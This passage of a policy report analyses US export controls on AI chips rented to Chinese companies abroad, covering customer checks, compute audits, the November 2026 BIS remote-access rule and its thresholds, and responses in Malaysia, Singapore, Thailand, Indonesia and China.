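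To learn about such a run, officials must find out who the user is, how much computing the user has bought and what the chips are doing. Avellar and Grunewald rate four ways to do this. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates a fifth, workload classification, which uses signals from the machines to infer the type of work.

| Check | Rating | What outsiders learn about the customer |
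|---|---|---|
| Enhanced KYC | Medium effectiveness | Owners, directors, main shareholders and planned use |
| Audits of KYC | Medium effectiveness | The same information, which an auditor also reads |
| Comparing use with line of business | Low effectiveness | Declared use, plus mostly public company records |
| Audits of computing sold | Medium effectiveness | How much computing the customer used, and when |
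| Workload classification | Usable now if the operator and customer cooperate | Patterns of power, memory and network use |

### Finding out who the customer is

Exporters already collect a buyer's name, address and financial statements. Avellar and Grunewald propose enhanced know-your-customer (KYC) checks for risky sales, in which exporters would also trace the buyer's owners and check everyone they find against US blacklists. Commercial software can do much of the searching, but its results depend on the company records it can reach, and offshore registries often do not publish who owns a company.

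In the Malaysian case, a simple check would have found only the local tenant in Kuala Lumpur. An enhanced check would have found the tenant's offshore parent and led the examiner to ask who owned it. But the data centre's operator already knew its Chinese customer and had itself suggested the local company. Operators are poorly placed to run these checks alone because they want the business.

KYC audits are meant to deal with this. An accredited auditor would review the checks, and BIS's software would compare the reports with shipping records to find customers an exporter had left out. That comparison works for chips that cross a border, but a tenant who takes over a lease creates no shipping record. Avellar and Grunewald describe enhanced KYC as a screen before export, not a way to monitor customers afterwards, so someone would have to repeat the check whenever a large lease changed hands.

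Ansari warns that a company refused by one provider can divide its work among several, or move to another country. Ansari therefore rates know-your-customer (KYC) checks as a near-term measure that still needs work, mainly because providers would have to share information with each other.

In November 2026, Nvidia reportedly told foreign cloud companies to earn at least 51% of their revenue outside China (Udinmwen, 2026, *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*). An accountant can check a percentage more easily than a chain of owners, but a large cloud company could comply and still rent thousands of chips to Chinese customers. Compliance also depends on how Nvidia counts the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies. Nscale earned 73% of its 2025 revenue from ByteDance's Singapore subsidiary, which would break the rule if Nvidia counted that revenue as Chinese but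 might not if Nvidia counted it as Singaporean.

### Measuring what the customer uses

Cloud companies already record how many chips each customer uses and for how long, for billing. An auditor could use those records to calculate a customer's total FLOP without seeing its data, code or weights. The calculation would be the same as the earlier one for the 300 servers in Malaysia (about 4.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP over 60 days, if they held H100s). Customers may still object, because a competitor who saw the total could estimate how large a model they could be training.

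The audit needs a compute limit to check against, and that limit determines which customers it flags. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. At that level, an auditor would not flag the Malaysian lease, and 60 days of training on INF Tech's chips in Jakarta would stay just below the limit. ByteDance's planned cluster of 36,000 chips would exceed it in about four days. A much lower limit would catch the smaller leases but subject many more ordinary customers to audits. Customers could also split a training run among several providers, so Avellar and Grunewald suggest that providers share warnings, as banks do about fraud.

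A less expensive check is to compare a customer's declared use with its line of business. An auditor might ask why a small biology laboratory needs thousands of chips. The method rates low because it would not expose a Chinese AI developer that says it is training AI, and a front company can choose a business that explains its orders.

Workload classification uses signals such as power draw, memory traffic and network traffic. Ansari reports that classifiers identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model, but nobody has systematically tested them against customers who disguise their work. Even at that accuracy, most flags could be wrong if large training runs are rare. Suppose an operator handles 1,000 jobs, 20 of them large training runs, and the classifier mislabels 5% of the large runs and 5% of the other jobs. It would flag 19 large runs and 49 other jobs, so nearly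 three out of four flags would be wrong.

Reinforcement learning makes training even harder to detect, because many runs spend most of their time generating rollouts, which is much the same work that chips do when answering customers' questions. A classifier designed to detect pre-training could miss it. Recognising a training run also does not reveal whose model it is, so officials would still need a know-your-customer (KYC) check.

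Scher and Thiergart expect that classifying workloads from outside signals would be difficult if a government were trying to cheat (*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, 2024). Temporary access to the customer's code would make it easier, but a company with valuable code would resist that far more than a count of its chip-hours. They see more promise in limiting the connections between groups of chips. A group of 128 could have fast links inside it but a connection to the outside just large enough to carry text. That would prevent efficient pre-training across many groups. It might not prevent reinforcement learning, which can manage with slower connections, unless the limit were very tight. At 4 megabits per second, enough for about 128,000 tokens per second, sending a 13-gigabyte weight update would take about seven hours.

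### What BIS has to work with

The Trump administration requested $450 million for BIS in fiscal year 2027. That would have to fund the agency's work on every kind of controlled export, not only AI chips. ByteDance's planned cluster in Malaysia would cost more than five times as much. Avellar and Grunewald say that BIS's budget is too small and its technology is outdated, and that the $450 million would not fully close the gap even if Congress approved it.

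Some of the checks are cheap. Timing replies is estimated to cost under $1 million for the chips' software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for landmarks, with the chipmakers expected to run the system. Inspecting known sites also looks manageable. Two week-long visits a year by a pair of inspectors to each of the 85 large data centres that the New York Times analysed in Southeast Asia would take about eight full-time inspectors. But the inspectors would need the host country's consent, and they would miss warehouses, smaller sites and anything that happened between visits.

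Following up on the results would take many more people. In Rajaraman and colleagues' system, one legitimate reply in 1,000 arrives too late. If 100,000 chips each replied once a day, officials would receive 100 false alarms daily. The engineers propose flagging a chip only after nine late replies in 1,000, which should cut false flags to about one in a million for each set of 1,000 replies. Checks on customers have no comparable fix, because a person has to read the ownership records and decide what they mean.

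Avellar and Grunewald want private auditors to do much of the monitoring, with BIS accrediting them and reviewing the riskiest cases. No such system exists yet. If exporters choose and pay their own auditors, BIS will also have to watch for auditors who are lenient with their clients.

### Whether imperfect checks are worth having

Avellar and Grunewald argue that a check can be useful even if smugglers can evade it, because evasion takes money and effort. IAPS compares location checks to a spam filter, which stops most unwanted mail even though a careful sender can still get through.

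Inspectors can make smuggling unprofitable even if they miss most shipments. Suppose a smuggler buys a server for $300,000, sells it in China for $390,000 and loses the whole server if inspectors catch the shipment. The smuggler breaks even when inspectors catch 23% of shipments (90,000 ÷ 390,000). If the server sells for twice what it cost, the break-even rate is 50%. Prices may rise as inspectors catch more, but then Chinese companies get fewer chips for their money, which is one aim of the controls.

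Several checks together should catch more violations than one, though perhaps not many more. Three checks that each catch half of all violations would together catch 87.5% if they were independent. But a well-made front company could pass the document check, the know-your-customer (KYC) check and the comparison with its line of business, so those three together might catch little more than one of them would alone.

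Passing a check can also create false confidence. Avellar and Grunewald note that international inspectors failed to detect Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme in the 1980s, partly because they relied on inspecting particular facilities. Avellar and Grunewald therefore want inspectors to look for undeclared activity as well as confirm what companies declare.

Good location checks could increase renting. AI Frontiers suggests that they might make Washington more willing to allow chip sales to countries with a high risk of smuggling. If operators there rent those chips to Chinese companies, the United States would have reduced smuggling but expanded the supply of legal or tolerated computing abroad. Location checks therefore help enforce limits on Chinese AI only if someone also checks who rents the chips.

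Raising costs is less effective against tenants than against smugglers. A tenant can cheaply register a new company in Kuala Lumpur, and if it loses a lease, it can take its latest checkpoint elsewhere. The data centre operator has much more to lose, because it owns the servers and needs Nvidia's approval to buy more. Pressure on operators is therefore more likely to work, whether through Nvidia's sales rules or legal duties on data centres.

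## US rules on computing for Chinese companies abroad

Until 19 November 2026, the United States had no rule specifically for data centres that rent chips to Chinese companies. Supplying those companies with more computing power than about 758 H100s provide now requires a US licence, even if the data centre is in Malaysia or Norway. A cluster like the one the four engineers used in March 2025 would be well over the limit, but much reinforcement learning would stay below it.

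### Why renting a chip was not an export

The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) apply to items such as chips, servers, software and technical information. They restrict sending an item to another country or passing it to a new user abroad. They also cover many items that foreign factories make with American technology, so US officials can regulate an Nvidia chip made in Taiwan that has never entered the United States.

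When a company rents a chip, the chip stays in its rack while the company's engineers log in, run their program and download the result. In January 2009, BIS issued an advisory opinion that providing computing capacity this way was not subject to the EAR, and it reaffirmed that view in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Similarly, BIS did not count it as an export when a company let foreigners use software on its US server, as long as they couldn't download the program or receive its code or a licence key.

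Nobody was training large language models in 2009. Today, a company that wants to train one can get almost all the benefits of owning chips by leasing them.

BIS restricted which chips Chinese companies could own abroad. Since 17 November 2023, exporters have needed a licence to send advanced chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or in Country Group D:5, the EAR's list of more than 20 countries under a US arms embargo, including China. An exporter therefore needed a licence to ship a server with these chips to ByteDance's subsidiary in Malaysia. On Wiley Rein's reading, a Malaysian operator could buy the same server and rent it to ByteDance without a licence.

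### Attempts to close the gap before November 2026

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have limited rentals indirectly, by capping the number of chips in most countries. It measured them in total processing performance (TPP), the US regulators' measure of a chip's power:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length of the numbers

An H100 does 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 989 × 16 = 15,824. Most countries, including Malaysia and Indonesia, would have received about 790 million TPP each through 2027, or roughly 50,000 H100s. According to a BIS FAQ, chips shipped under an ordinary licence would have counted against the host country's total, while some approved companies would have had their own allocations. ByteDance's planned cluster of 36,000 Blackwell chips comes to about 1.3 billion TPP, more than Malaysia's whole allocation.

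The AI diffusion rule was less strict about small shipments. Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking* describes an exception for up to 26.9 million TPP (total processing performance) a year to a single recipient, or about 1,700 H100s. The exception did not cover shipments for Chinese companies' own use, but it shows what the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) then considered a low volume.

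In May 2025, BIS announced that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule and issued guidance on training AI models. BIS warned that a supplier might need a licence if the supplier knew that a cloud provider would train a model for a Chinese company and that the model would serve military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. The guidance gave operators a reason to ask what their tenants were doing, but it did not create a general licence requirement for training commercial models.

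In January 2026, BIS began reviewing applications to sell H200-class chips to China case by case, instead of presuming that it would refuse them. Buyers in China had to check their own customers, and exporters had to confirm that no banned user would get access to the chips, even remotely, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis (2026). These conditions were meant to stop blacklisted organisations from logging in to chips in China, and did not address Chinese companies logging in to chips in Malaysia.

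That month the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the Commerce Department control the remote use of an item as well as its export. The bill went to the Senate and does not appear to have become law by early December 2026.

The Diffusion Rule moved the 2023 licence requirement for Chinese-headquartered companies to a different section of the EAR, as Hogan Lovells explains. When BIS stopped enforcing the Diffusion Rule, it was unclear whether that requirement still applied. On 31 May 2026, BIS (2026) issued guidance that it did, because the requirement predated the Diffusion Rule. The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) notes that the requirement applies to Chinese companies' subsidiaries wherever they are. In June, BIS added that the guidance covered servers containing the chips as well as the chips themselves.

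It is unclear how many chips exporters had sent to such subsidiaries in the intervening year, according to NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms*. The guidance did not require data centres to stop using those chips. It also did not make clear how the rules apply to an independent operator with Chinese tenants.

### What the November 2026 rule requires

The new BIS rule requires a licence to export, re-export or transfer an advanced chip if the person doing so knows it will go to a data centre that provides "a significant volume of computing power" to Chinese companies. The threshold is 12 million TPP in total, and BIS will review applications case by case. The rule still does not define renting as an export. It applies to data centres anywhere abroad and depends on where the customer has its headquarters, although *Commerce moves to place new restrictions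 on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) describes the restrictions as covering data centres in arms-embargoed countries.

Chips that were shipped lawfully can need a licence later. If an operator buys chips for other customers and then starts providing more than 12 million TPP to Chinese customers, whoever makes the transfer, whether the owner, the operator or someone else, must get a licence. This covers cases like that of the Beijing company that took over an American cloud company's lease for 200 servers in Malaysia. If each server held eight H100s, the lease covered about 25 million TPP.

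Operators also have to add up computing across linked data centres. Morrison Foerster describes these as facilities that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole, including over digital connections. Two halls in Johor that work as one cluster would share a single limit of 12 million TPP. The firm advises operators with several sites to consider separating the computing they provide to Chinese customers from the rest.

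BIS is less clear about how to count several Chinese customers at one site. It refers in one place to access for "an entity" and elsewhere to "companies". If each customer had its own limit, a data centre with ten Chinese tenants could supply 120 million TPP without a licence. Applying one limit to the tenants' combined computing power is the safer reading, and it fits Morrison Foerster's advice.

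Data centres that were already above the threshold when BIS published the rule have 90 days (until 17 February 2027) to obtain a licence to continue. Those that continue without one will "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster also describes a 30-day exemption for some shipments already on their way.

The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, the software that chooses which videos or products to show people. ByteDance could therefore keep renting a large cluster to run TikTok's recommendations. But the same Nvidia chips can usually train a language model too, so the operator has to know who the customer is and what it is using the chips for.

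Under a second requirement, exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, which BIS considers to have a higher-than-normal risk of diversion. This applies whoever the final customer is, unless the chips are for a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in the United States. That exemption requires monthly reports, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). The exemption does not cover the data-centre requirement, so an American cloud company could send chips to Johor without a licence but would need one to rent 1,000 H100s there to Alibaba.

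BIS also tightened the checks on factories that make advanced chips for designers in countries where those chips now need a licence. Otherwise, a Chinese company might have used a foreign subsidiary to order chips of its own design. The rule places no new limits on the data or weights a customer brings in or takes home, and it formally repealed the Diffusion Rule's control on weights.

The rule does not appear to cover Chinese companies' rental of chips that stay in American data centres, because the licence requirement applies when a chip leaves the United States or is transferred or put to a new use abroad. The Remote Access Security Act could give the Commerce Department power to regulate these rentals too.

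### How much computing 12 million TPP is

A B200 does about 2,250 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of about 36,000. When a chip's TPP varies with bit length, the EAR use the highest figure. A B300 is no faster than a B200 at 16-bit arithmetic, but Nvidia's figures for 4-bit arithmetic give it a TPP of about 54,000, so an operator can provide fewer B300s than B200s before it needs a licence.

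| Chip | TPP per chip | Chips within 12 million TPP | Full eight-chip servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 or H200 | 15,824 | 758 | 94 |
| B200 | about 36,000 | about 333 | 41 |
| B300 | about 54,000 | about 222 | 27 |

Most of the overseas deals that journalists have reported would far exceed the threshold. The figures below assume eight H100s per server when the chip type is unreported. They also assume 36,000 TPP for every Blackwell chip.

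| Deal | Chips | Million TPP | Compared with the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 200-server lease in Malaysia | 1,600 | 25 | 2.1 times |
| The March 2025 run in Malaysia | 2,400 | 38 | 3.2 times |
| ByteDance's lease in Norway | over 2,000 | over 72 | over 6 times |
| INF Tech in Jakarta | 2,304 | 83 | 6.9 times |
| ByteDance's planned cluster in Malaysia | 36,000 | 1,296 | 108 times |

Chinese companies could not keep much of this capacity by splitting it into smaller leases. If they rented 758 H100s at each of the 85 large data centres in Southeast Asia that the New York Times analysed, they would have about 64,000. Renting the million H100 equivalents that the Institute for Progress expected them to have overseas would take more than 1,300 separate sites below the threshold.

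### How much reinforcement learning fits under the threshold

The threshold limits how many chips a customer can use at once, but not how long it can use them. At 35% utilisation, 758 H100s can do about 1.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 60 days, or 8.3 × 10²⁴ in a year. A team could pre-train a model like DeepSeek-V3 on them in about five months.

Pre-training one of today's leading Chinese models would take much longer. Kimi K3.1 Pro uses about 104 billion parameters per token. If Moonshot trained it on 35 trillion tokens, the same number as LongCat 2.0, pre-training took 6 × 104 billion × 35 trillion, or about 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That would take 758 H100s more than two and a half years.

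The published RL runs are much smaller. DeepSeek used 147,000 H800 hours for R1 and its predecessor, which would take just over eight days on 758 chips. DeepSeek-V3.2's post-training, at a rough minimum of 280,000 hours, would take about 15 days on the same number of chips. An H800 does as much arithmetic as an H100, so the 512 H800s that MiniMax used for M1 totaled only 8.1 million TPP.

Even RL on a model the size of Kimi K3.1 Pro might be possible, though slow. If it used a tenth of the estimated pre-training compute, it would need 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or about 96 days on 758 H100s, and generating the rollouts would add to that time. Memory would also be tight, because at 14 bytes per parameter the weights and training state would fill about 39 of the chips' 61 terabytes.

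TPP is also a poor measure of how quickly a chip can generate text. An H200 has the same TPP as an H100, but it has more memory and reads it 43% faster, so a team doing RL gets more from 758 H200s than from 758 H100s. The threshold for data centres counts only TPP, though BIS could have taken memory speed into account. Its January 2026 rule on sales to China set a limit on memory speed of 6,500 gigabytes per second, alongside a limit of 21,000 TPP per chip (BIS, 2026).

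A team might also spread the work over several sites, as Cursor did for Composer 2. Under the new rule, BIS could argue that such sites were linked because they shared a workload. That argument would be harder to make if the sites belonged to unrelated operators. Each operator might see only one customer using a few hundred chips and not know about the other sites. The licence requirement depends on what the chip supplier knows, which includes being aware that something is highly probable.

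The threshold is therefore much better at stopping a Chinese company from pre-training a leading model abroad than from improving one there. Lowering it would restrict more RL, but a threshold of 2 million TPP, for example, would also require an operator to get a licence to rent 16 standard H100 servers to a Chinese bank. Morrison Foerster advises the industry to consider commenting on the threshold, and BIS will accept comments until 19 January 2027.

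### Whether the rule covers engineers on site

BIS calls the rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, and its summary refers to data centres that "remotely supply" computing. The rule might therefore seem not to cover a team that flew to Kuala Lumpur and worked beside the servers.

The licence requirement that BIS then describes is broader. It covers "direct or indirect access" to computing power, provided "to or for" a company with headquarters in China. The requirement depends on where the company or its ultimate parent is based, so it should apply whether the company's engineers work from Beijing or on site. "For" should also cover a local contractor that trains a model on a Chinese company's behalf. A team that works on site could use the preamble to argue that the requirement doesn't apply, but that probably wouldn't be enough to avoid it.

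The House's Remote Access Security Act is narrower on this point. It defines remote access as using an item over a network from somewhere other than where the item is. That would cover engineers who logged in from China, but might not cover those who worked only at the data centre.

If the March 2025 project began today, the operator would almost certainly need a licence. The customer's local company in Kuala Lumpur would not remove that requirement, because the rule applies according to the customer's ultimate parent. The rule also requires "robust due diligence" into direct and indirect ownership, and the operator already knew who its customer was. Carrying the training data on drives would not avoid the licence requirement either, because the rule concerns the use of the chips.

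An operator that did not know would be in a stronger position, but it would have to show that it had looked into the company's ownership and had not ignored warning signs, such as a new firm that had no staff but wanted to rent 300 servers.

### Whether earlier rentals were lawful

BIS presents the rule as "a logical extension of existing controls". It also makes claims about the legal status of earlier data-centre projects with Chinese users, and Morrison Foerster calls those claims "significant but contestable".

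The 2023 requirement covers chips that are "for" a company headquartered in China, and much of the argument could depend on the word "for". Read broadly, it could include a server that a Malaysian operator bought specifically to rent to such a company. INF Tech's chips in Jakarta would be an obvious example, because Indosat bought the racks only after it had INF Tech's contract. On a narrower reading, the chips were for Indosat, which owned and ran them, and INF Tech bought a service.

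The advisory opinions of 2009 and 2014 support the narrower reading. The November rule does too, because much of it would have been unnecessary if the 2023 requirement had already covered chips bought for Chinese tenants. But neither opinion considered a deal in which the supplier found the Chinese customer first and then sold the servers to an operator. An exporter in that position could hardly claim not to know who would use them.

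Under the May 2026 guidance, data centres that may have received chips without a valid licence can go on using and servicing them "until further notice from BIS", according to Hogan Lovells. Operators therefore do not have to shut down for now, but BIS has not ruled out penalties for the original shipments.

The uncertainty is awkward for any operator that needs a licence by 17 February, because it would probably have to explain in its application which Chinese companies it serves and how much computing it gives them. If BIS takes the broad view of the 2023 requirement, the operator might be disclosing a violation by its supplier or by itself. If it says nothing and continues the service, it risks losing access to new chips.

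The case for penalising the March 2025 rental looks weaker than the case for penalising a server purchase made for a Chinese customer. Nobody has reported when the Malaysian data centre's operator bought its servers or whether it bought them for the tenant. But the tenant had already used the site in July 2024, so the operator may have expected it to return.

### Early effects and doubts about enforcement

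BIS released the 132-page rule on 16 November, and it took effect three days later, leaving companies little time to prepare. According to Johnson, the Commerce Department relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to issue it without asking for comments first. Days earlier, The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* had reported that the rule could help the department answer its critics.

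Chinese companies rushed to reserve computing abroad after the announcement. The 90-day period helps explain the hurry, since it applies only to services that data centres were already providing when BIS published the rule. A reservation for servers that had not yet arrived might not qualify.

Nvidia had to stop selling to most buyers in the five countries until BIS issued licences, even if the buyer had no Chinese customers. A Malaysian university now faces the same licence requirement as a cloud company that rents to ByteDance. American cloud companies have an advantage over local ones because their shipments are exempt as long as the exporter files the reports. China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures on 17 November, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026).

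The rule's strictness will depend largely on how BIS handles licence applications. BIS has not committed to refusing them, so it could approve most existing services with conditions or reject nearly all of them. It could also take a long time to decide, and an operator planning to spend $100 million on servers would probably not go ahead without an answer.

The rule has raised doubts about whether BIS can administer it well, because the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote it, according to BIS (2026). Stan quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank: "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS". BIS staff still have to answer exporters' questions, assess applications and investigate violations. The agency has published reporting instructions and answers to common questions, which should help with routine cases.

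Operators who do not apply will be harder to find, because a change of tenant leaves no shipping record. The recommender exception adds to the difficulty, because an inspector who finds ByteDance using 5,000 chips must also work out whether the chips are ranking videos or training a model, and ByteDance could switch from one to the other overnight.

The US government has strong leverage over operators that want to grow, because it can block their next shipment of chips. It has also threatened countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and tighter chip controls. Both threats are less effective against an operator that already has all the servers it needs and is in a country that decides not to cooperate. Its Nvidia chips can keep working for years without another delivery, and the rule doesn't let BIS switch them off.

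## Rules in Southeast Asia and China

To enforce its rule abroad, the United States needs other governments to admit inspectors, share company records and make arrests. Malaysia and Singapore have promised to act against chip smugglers, but neither bans renting chips to a Chinese company or flying that company's data in and its model weights out. China restricts some of the data that leaves the country, and a team carrying drives abroad is more likely to break Chinese rules than Southeast Asian ones.

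### Malaysia's inquiry into the March 2025 trip

Malaysia's Ministry of Investment, Trade and Industry (MITI) began its inquiry in June 2025, after the Journal reported the trip. According to Bernama, the national news agency, MITI said servers with Nvidia chips were not controlled goods under the Strategic Trade Act 2010, Malaysia's main export-control law. It added that data centres could make their own commercial decisions within Malaysian law. Fortune reports that the ministry also said circumventing export controls was illegal, but nobody had alleged that the chips in this case left the country.

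MITI does not appear to have published a finding on the trip. Its closest statement came in July 2025, when the minister, Tengku Zafrul Aziz, said officials had found no evidence of large-scale chip smuggling (Free Malaysia Today, *No evidence of AI chip smuggling, says Tengku Zafrul*, 2025). That statement did not cover the trip, because the engineers had used chips that stayed in Malaysia.

Officials were already concentrating on smuggling before the trip became public. In March 2025 Washington asked Malaysia to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips, and Zafrul formed a task force with the digital minister to tighten regulation of data centres, according to Fortune (2025). The four engineers were probably working in Malaysia by then. That April the police began investigating whether smugglers were using Malaysia as a transit hub or working through local proxy companies, according to The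 Straits Times' *Malaysia probing alleged Nvidia AI chip diversion since April 2025* (2026). In November 2026 the home minister declined to say whether the police had found any evidence (Malaysiakini's *Cops probing alleged Nvidia chip diversion since April 2025, says Saifuddin*).

The trip could also have raised questions under Malaysian immigration and company law. Foreigners need a pass to work in Malaysia, and since April 2024 companies there have had to report who ultimately owns them. The ownership rule would apply to the customer's Kuala Lumpur company, which had an offshore parent. Nobody has reported that the engineers or their employer broke either law.

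### The July 2025 permit rule

On 14 July 2025, Malaysia's trade ministry, MITI, announced that anyone exporting high-performance AI chips of US origin, or moving them through Malaysia, would need a Strategic Trade Permit. MITI's *Export, Transshipment and Transit of High-Performance AI Chips of US Origin* (2025) bases this on section 12 of the Strategic Trade Act, a catch-all for items that are not on Malaysia's list of strategic goods. Anyone who knows or has reasonable grounds to suspect that such an item will be misused must notify the authorities at least 30 days before moving it.

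The announcement covers "all" exports of these chips, but section 12 depends on what the exporter knows or suspects. An exporter with no reason for suspicion could argue that it needs no permit. Putting the chips on the strategic list would remove that argument, and MITI said it was considering doing so.

Malaysia introduced the rule under US pressure, according to the law firm Miller Chevalier's *Collmann Griffin Comments on Malaysian Data Center Slowdown in Reuters*. The rule also followed an embarrassing case in which Singapore said servers had gone to Malaysia and might then have gone elsewhere. MITI maintained that the case did not violate the Strategic Trade Act (The Star's *No violation of STA 2010 in recent Nvidia case* (2025)). But Zafrul said local investigators had found no evidence that the servers ever reached the data centre that had supposedly bought them.

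A Malaysian operator that ships its servers to Shanghai now risks prosecution in Malaysia as well as in the United States. The permit rule does not stop the operator from renting the same servers to a Shanghai company, and it does not cover drives of data or weights, so it would not have affected the March 2025 trip.

### Singapore's position

Singapore leaves enforcement of American export controls to the United States but punishes companies that lie (Wong Pei Ting, *S’pore working with US on chip export enforcement as Megaspeed probe continues*, The Straits Times, 2026). Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said in November 2026, "We do not enforce America's export controls", and added that Singapore did not want companies to use it to get around them. The two governments are working on a way for US officials to enforce the controls themselves, with Singapore sharing information.

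Prosecutors took the same approach in charging three men with fraud over server sales, accusing them of lying to suppliers. The Megaspeed inquiry has so far had a milder result. Police issued Alice Huang a stern warning for knowingly giving them inaccurate information, and Singapore barred her from returning, according to Tham (2026) in *S’pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use*.

A Chinese company that rents chips openly therefore has little to fear from Singapore's police, but one that lies to a server supplier about who the customer is may have committed fraud. The company that sent the four engineers rented through a Singapore subsidiary in 2024, but the data centre's operator knew who the customer was, so the operator, at least, was not deceived.

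Most of the trade is also outside the reach of Singapore's customs officers. Tham writes that Singapore accounted for 22% of Nvidia's revenue from chip sales in 2025, but that only 1% of the chips were used there. The prime minister said his government did not have full information on where the chips ended up, and that the United States had not supplied everything Singapore had asked for.

### What the host governments stand to lose

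Malaysia approved RM123.5 billion (about $30 billion) of data-centre and cloud investment in the first nine months of 2026, more than a third of all the investment it approved. Across the whole economy, about RM60 billion of foreign investment came from the United States and around RM38 billion each from China and Singapore (Mustaffa, 2026, *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’*). Falling out with either the United States or China would therefore be expensive for Malaysia.

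Mustaffa puts the maximum electricity demand of Malaysia's 117 data centres at about 23,500 megawatts, more than the Malaysian peninsula's record peak demand of about 20,000 megawatts in 2024. Most of the data-centre demand must be planned rather than in use, because Southeast Asia's four main host countries together had only about 2,000 megawatts of data-centre capacity in mid-2025. One former project manager told Mustaffa that operators had reserved large amounts of power to lock in the price, with half of the capacity set aside for Chinese clients.

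Water is another constraint. The state of Johor said in late 2025 that it had stopped approving the data centres that use the most water. A government short of power and water has its own reasons to be selective about new projects. Miller Chevalier cites a Reuters report that Malaysia is slowing the sector's growth in a way that also limits Chinese companies' access to chips.

Thailand has less at stake so far, but its institutions disagree about how much the US rule will affect it. The Board of Investment says the rule will not affect the country because its main digital investors are American, according to bangkokbiznews' *‘BOI’ มั่นใจสหรัฐคุมส่งออกชิปไม่กระทบไทย ชี้อนุมัติโครงการคุณภาพ* (2026). The central bank expects a limited impact, though its forecast is more conditional (Thailand Business News' *Bank of Thailand Sees Limited Impact from US AI Chip Curbs* (2026)). The Thailand Development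 Research Institute, a think tank, warned of disruption to data-centre projects worth 750 billion baht (roughly $23 billion), bangkokbiznews reported in December 2026. It said the risk depends partly on how close each company is to Chinese firms. The US claim that Moonshot used GB300 chips in Thailand fits the think tank's warning better than the other two forecasts.

### Responses to the November 2026 rule

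Two days after the announcement, Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said data-centre operators must comply with the US rule (AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*, 2026). He also asked Washington to explain how the rule treats data-centre services to third parties, the part that affects Chinese tenants (The Star's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, investigates alleged re-exports*, 2026). Malaysia is separately reviewing, under its own law, whether companies re-exported imported chips (Alhadjri and Zain's *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister*, 2026).

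Malaysia went further after the United States blacklisted Megaspeed and six related companies on 23 November. MITI had the country's investment agency tell data centres not to host those companies, lease space to them or provide them with services. One of the seven, Apex Enterprise Solutions, is the Singapore subsidiary of the Chinese company Alibaba.

On 1 December, Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim accepted US conditions on exports by American companies that make chips in Malaysia, but refused to stop companies from China or elsewhere from investing there and producing chips for their own markets (The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026)). His examples concerned manufacturing, so it is unclear what Malaysia would do if the United States demanded that it expel Chinese tenants.

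Indonesia's communications minister, Meutya Hafid, urged operators to know both their customers and what those customers use the computing for. Antara News' *Indonesia prepares 3 measures to address US AI chip export controls* (2026) calls the second principle "Know Your Customer's Workload". An operator that followed it would have asked INF Tech what it was training in Jakarta. Hafid did not announce a new legal duty. She also promised talks with Washington to keep chips available to Indonesian companies that comply. By 1 December the United States was offering to cooperate with Indonesia on secure AI exports (Antara News' *US ready to build secure AI export framework with Indonesia* (2026)).

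Investors reacted faster than governments. Bankers said about half of the financing deals for new Malaysian data centres had stalled even before the rule came out, according to *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling* (Teoh, 2026). In Thailand, an industry source told The Nation that operators would have to pay for verification systems and specialist staff, and might fill less of their capacity (*US AI chip rules for 5 countries due Nov 19*, 2026). A lender that refuses to fund a data centre with Chinese tenants can keep those tenants out even if local law doesn't change.

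### China's rules on sending data abroad

China regulates outgoing data mainly through its Data Security Law and Personal Information Protection Law, both from 2021. Under rules that the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, issued in March 2024, an ordinary company must pass a government security assessment before it sends abroad any of the following:

- any "important data", meaning data that could harm national security, the economy or public safety if it leaked
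- personal information on more than one million people in a year
- sensitive personal information, such as medical or biometric records, on more than 10,000 people in a year

Smaller transfers of personal information can require a standard contract or a certificate instead, though some are exempt. A company can treat its data as not important unless a regulator has told the company otherwise or published a notice that covers the data.

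These rules don't exempt data on a drive or data that a company sends to its own foreign subsidiary. The images and videos that the four engineers carried are the most likely problem. If half of the 80 terabytes was images of half a megabyte each, the engineers carried 80 million images. The company would have reached the limit of one million people if one image in 80 showed a different identifiable person in China. Fines for serious breaches reach 10 million yuan ($1.5 million) for important data, and 50 million yuan or 5% of annual revenue for personal information.

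The company could have avoided the problem by removing or anonymising such images during its eight weeks of preparation. Nobody has reported whether it did, or whether it applied for an assessment.

A 1993 Chinese customs rule bars travellers from taking computer storage media containing state secrets out of the country. Ordinary training data would not count as state secrets, but a developer working with a government ministry or the military might hold some data that did.

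### Whether China's technology controls cover weights

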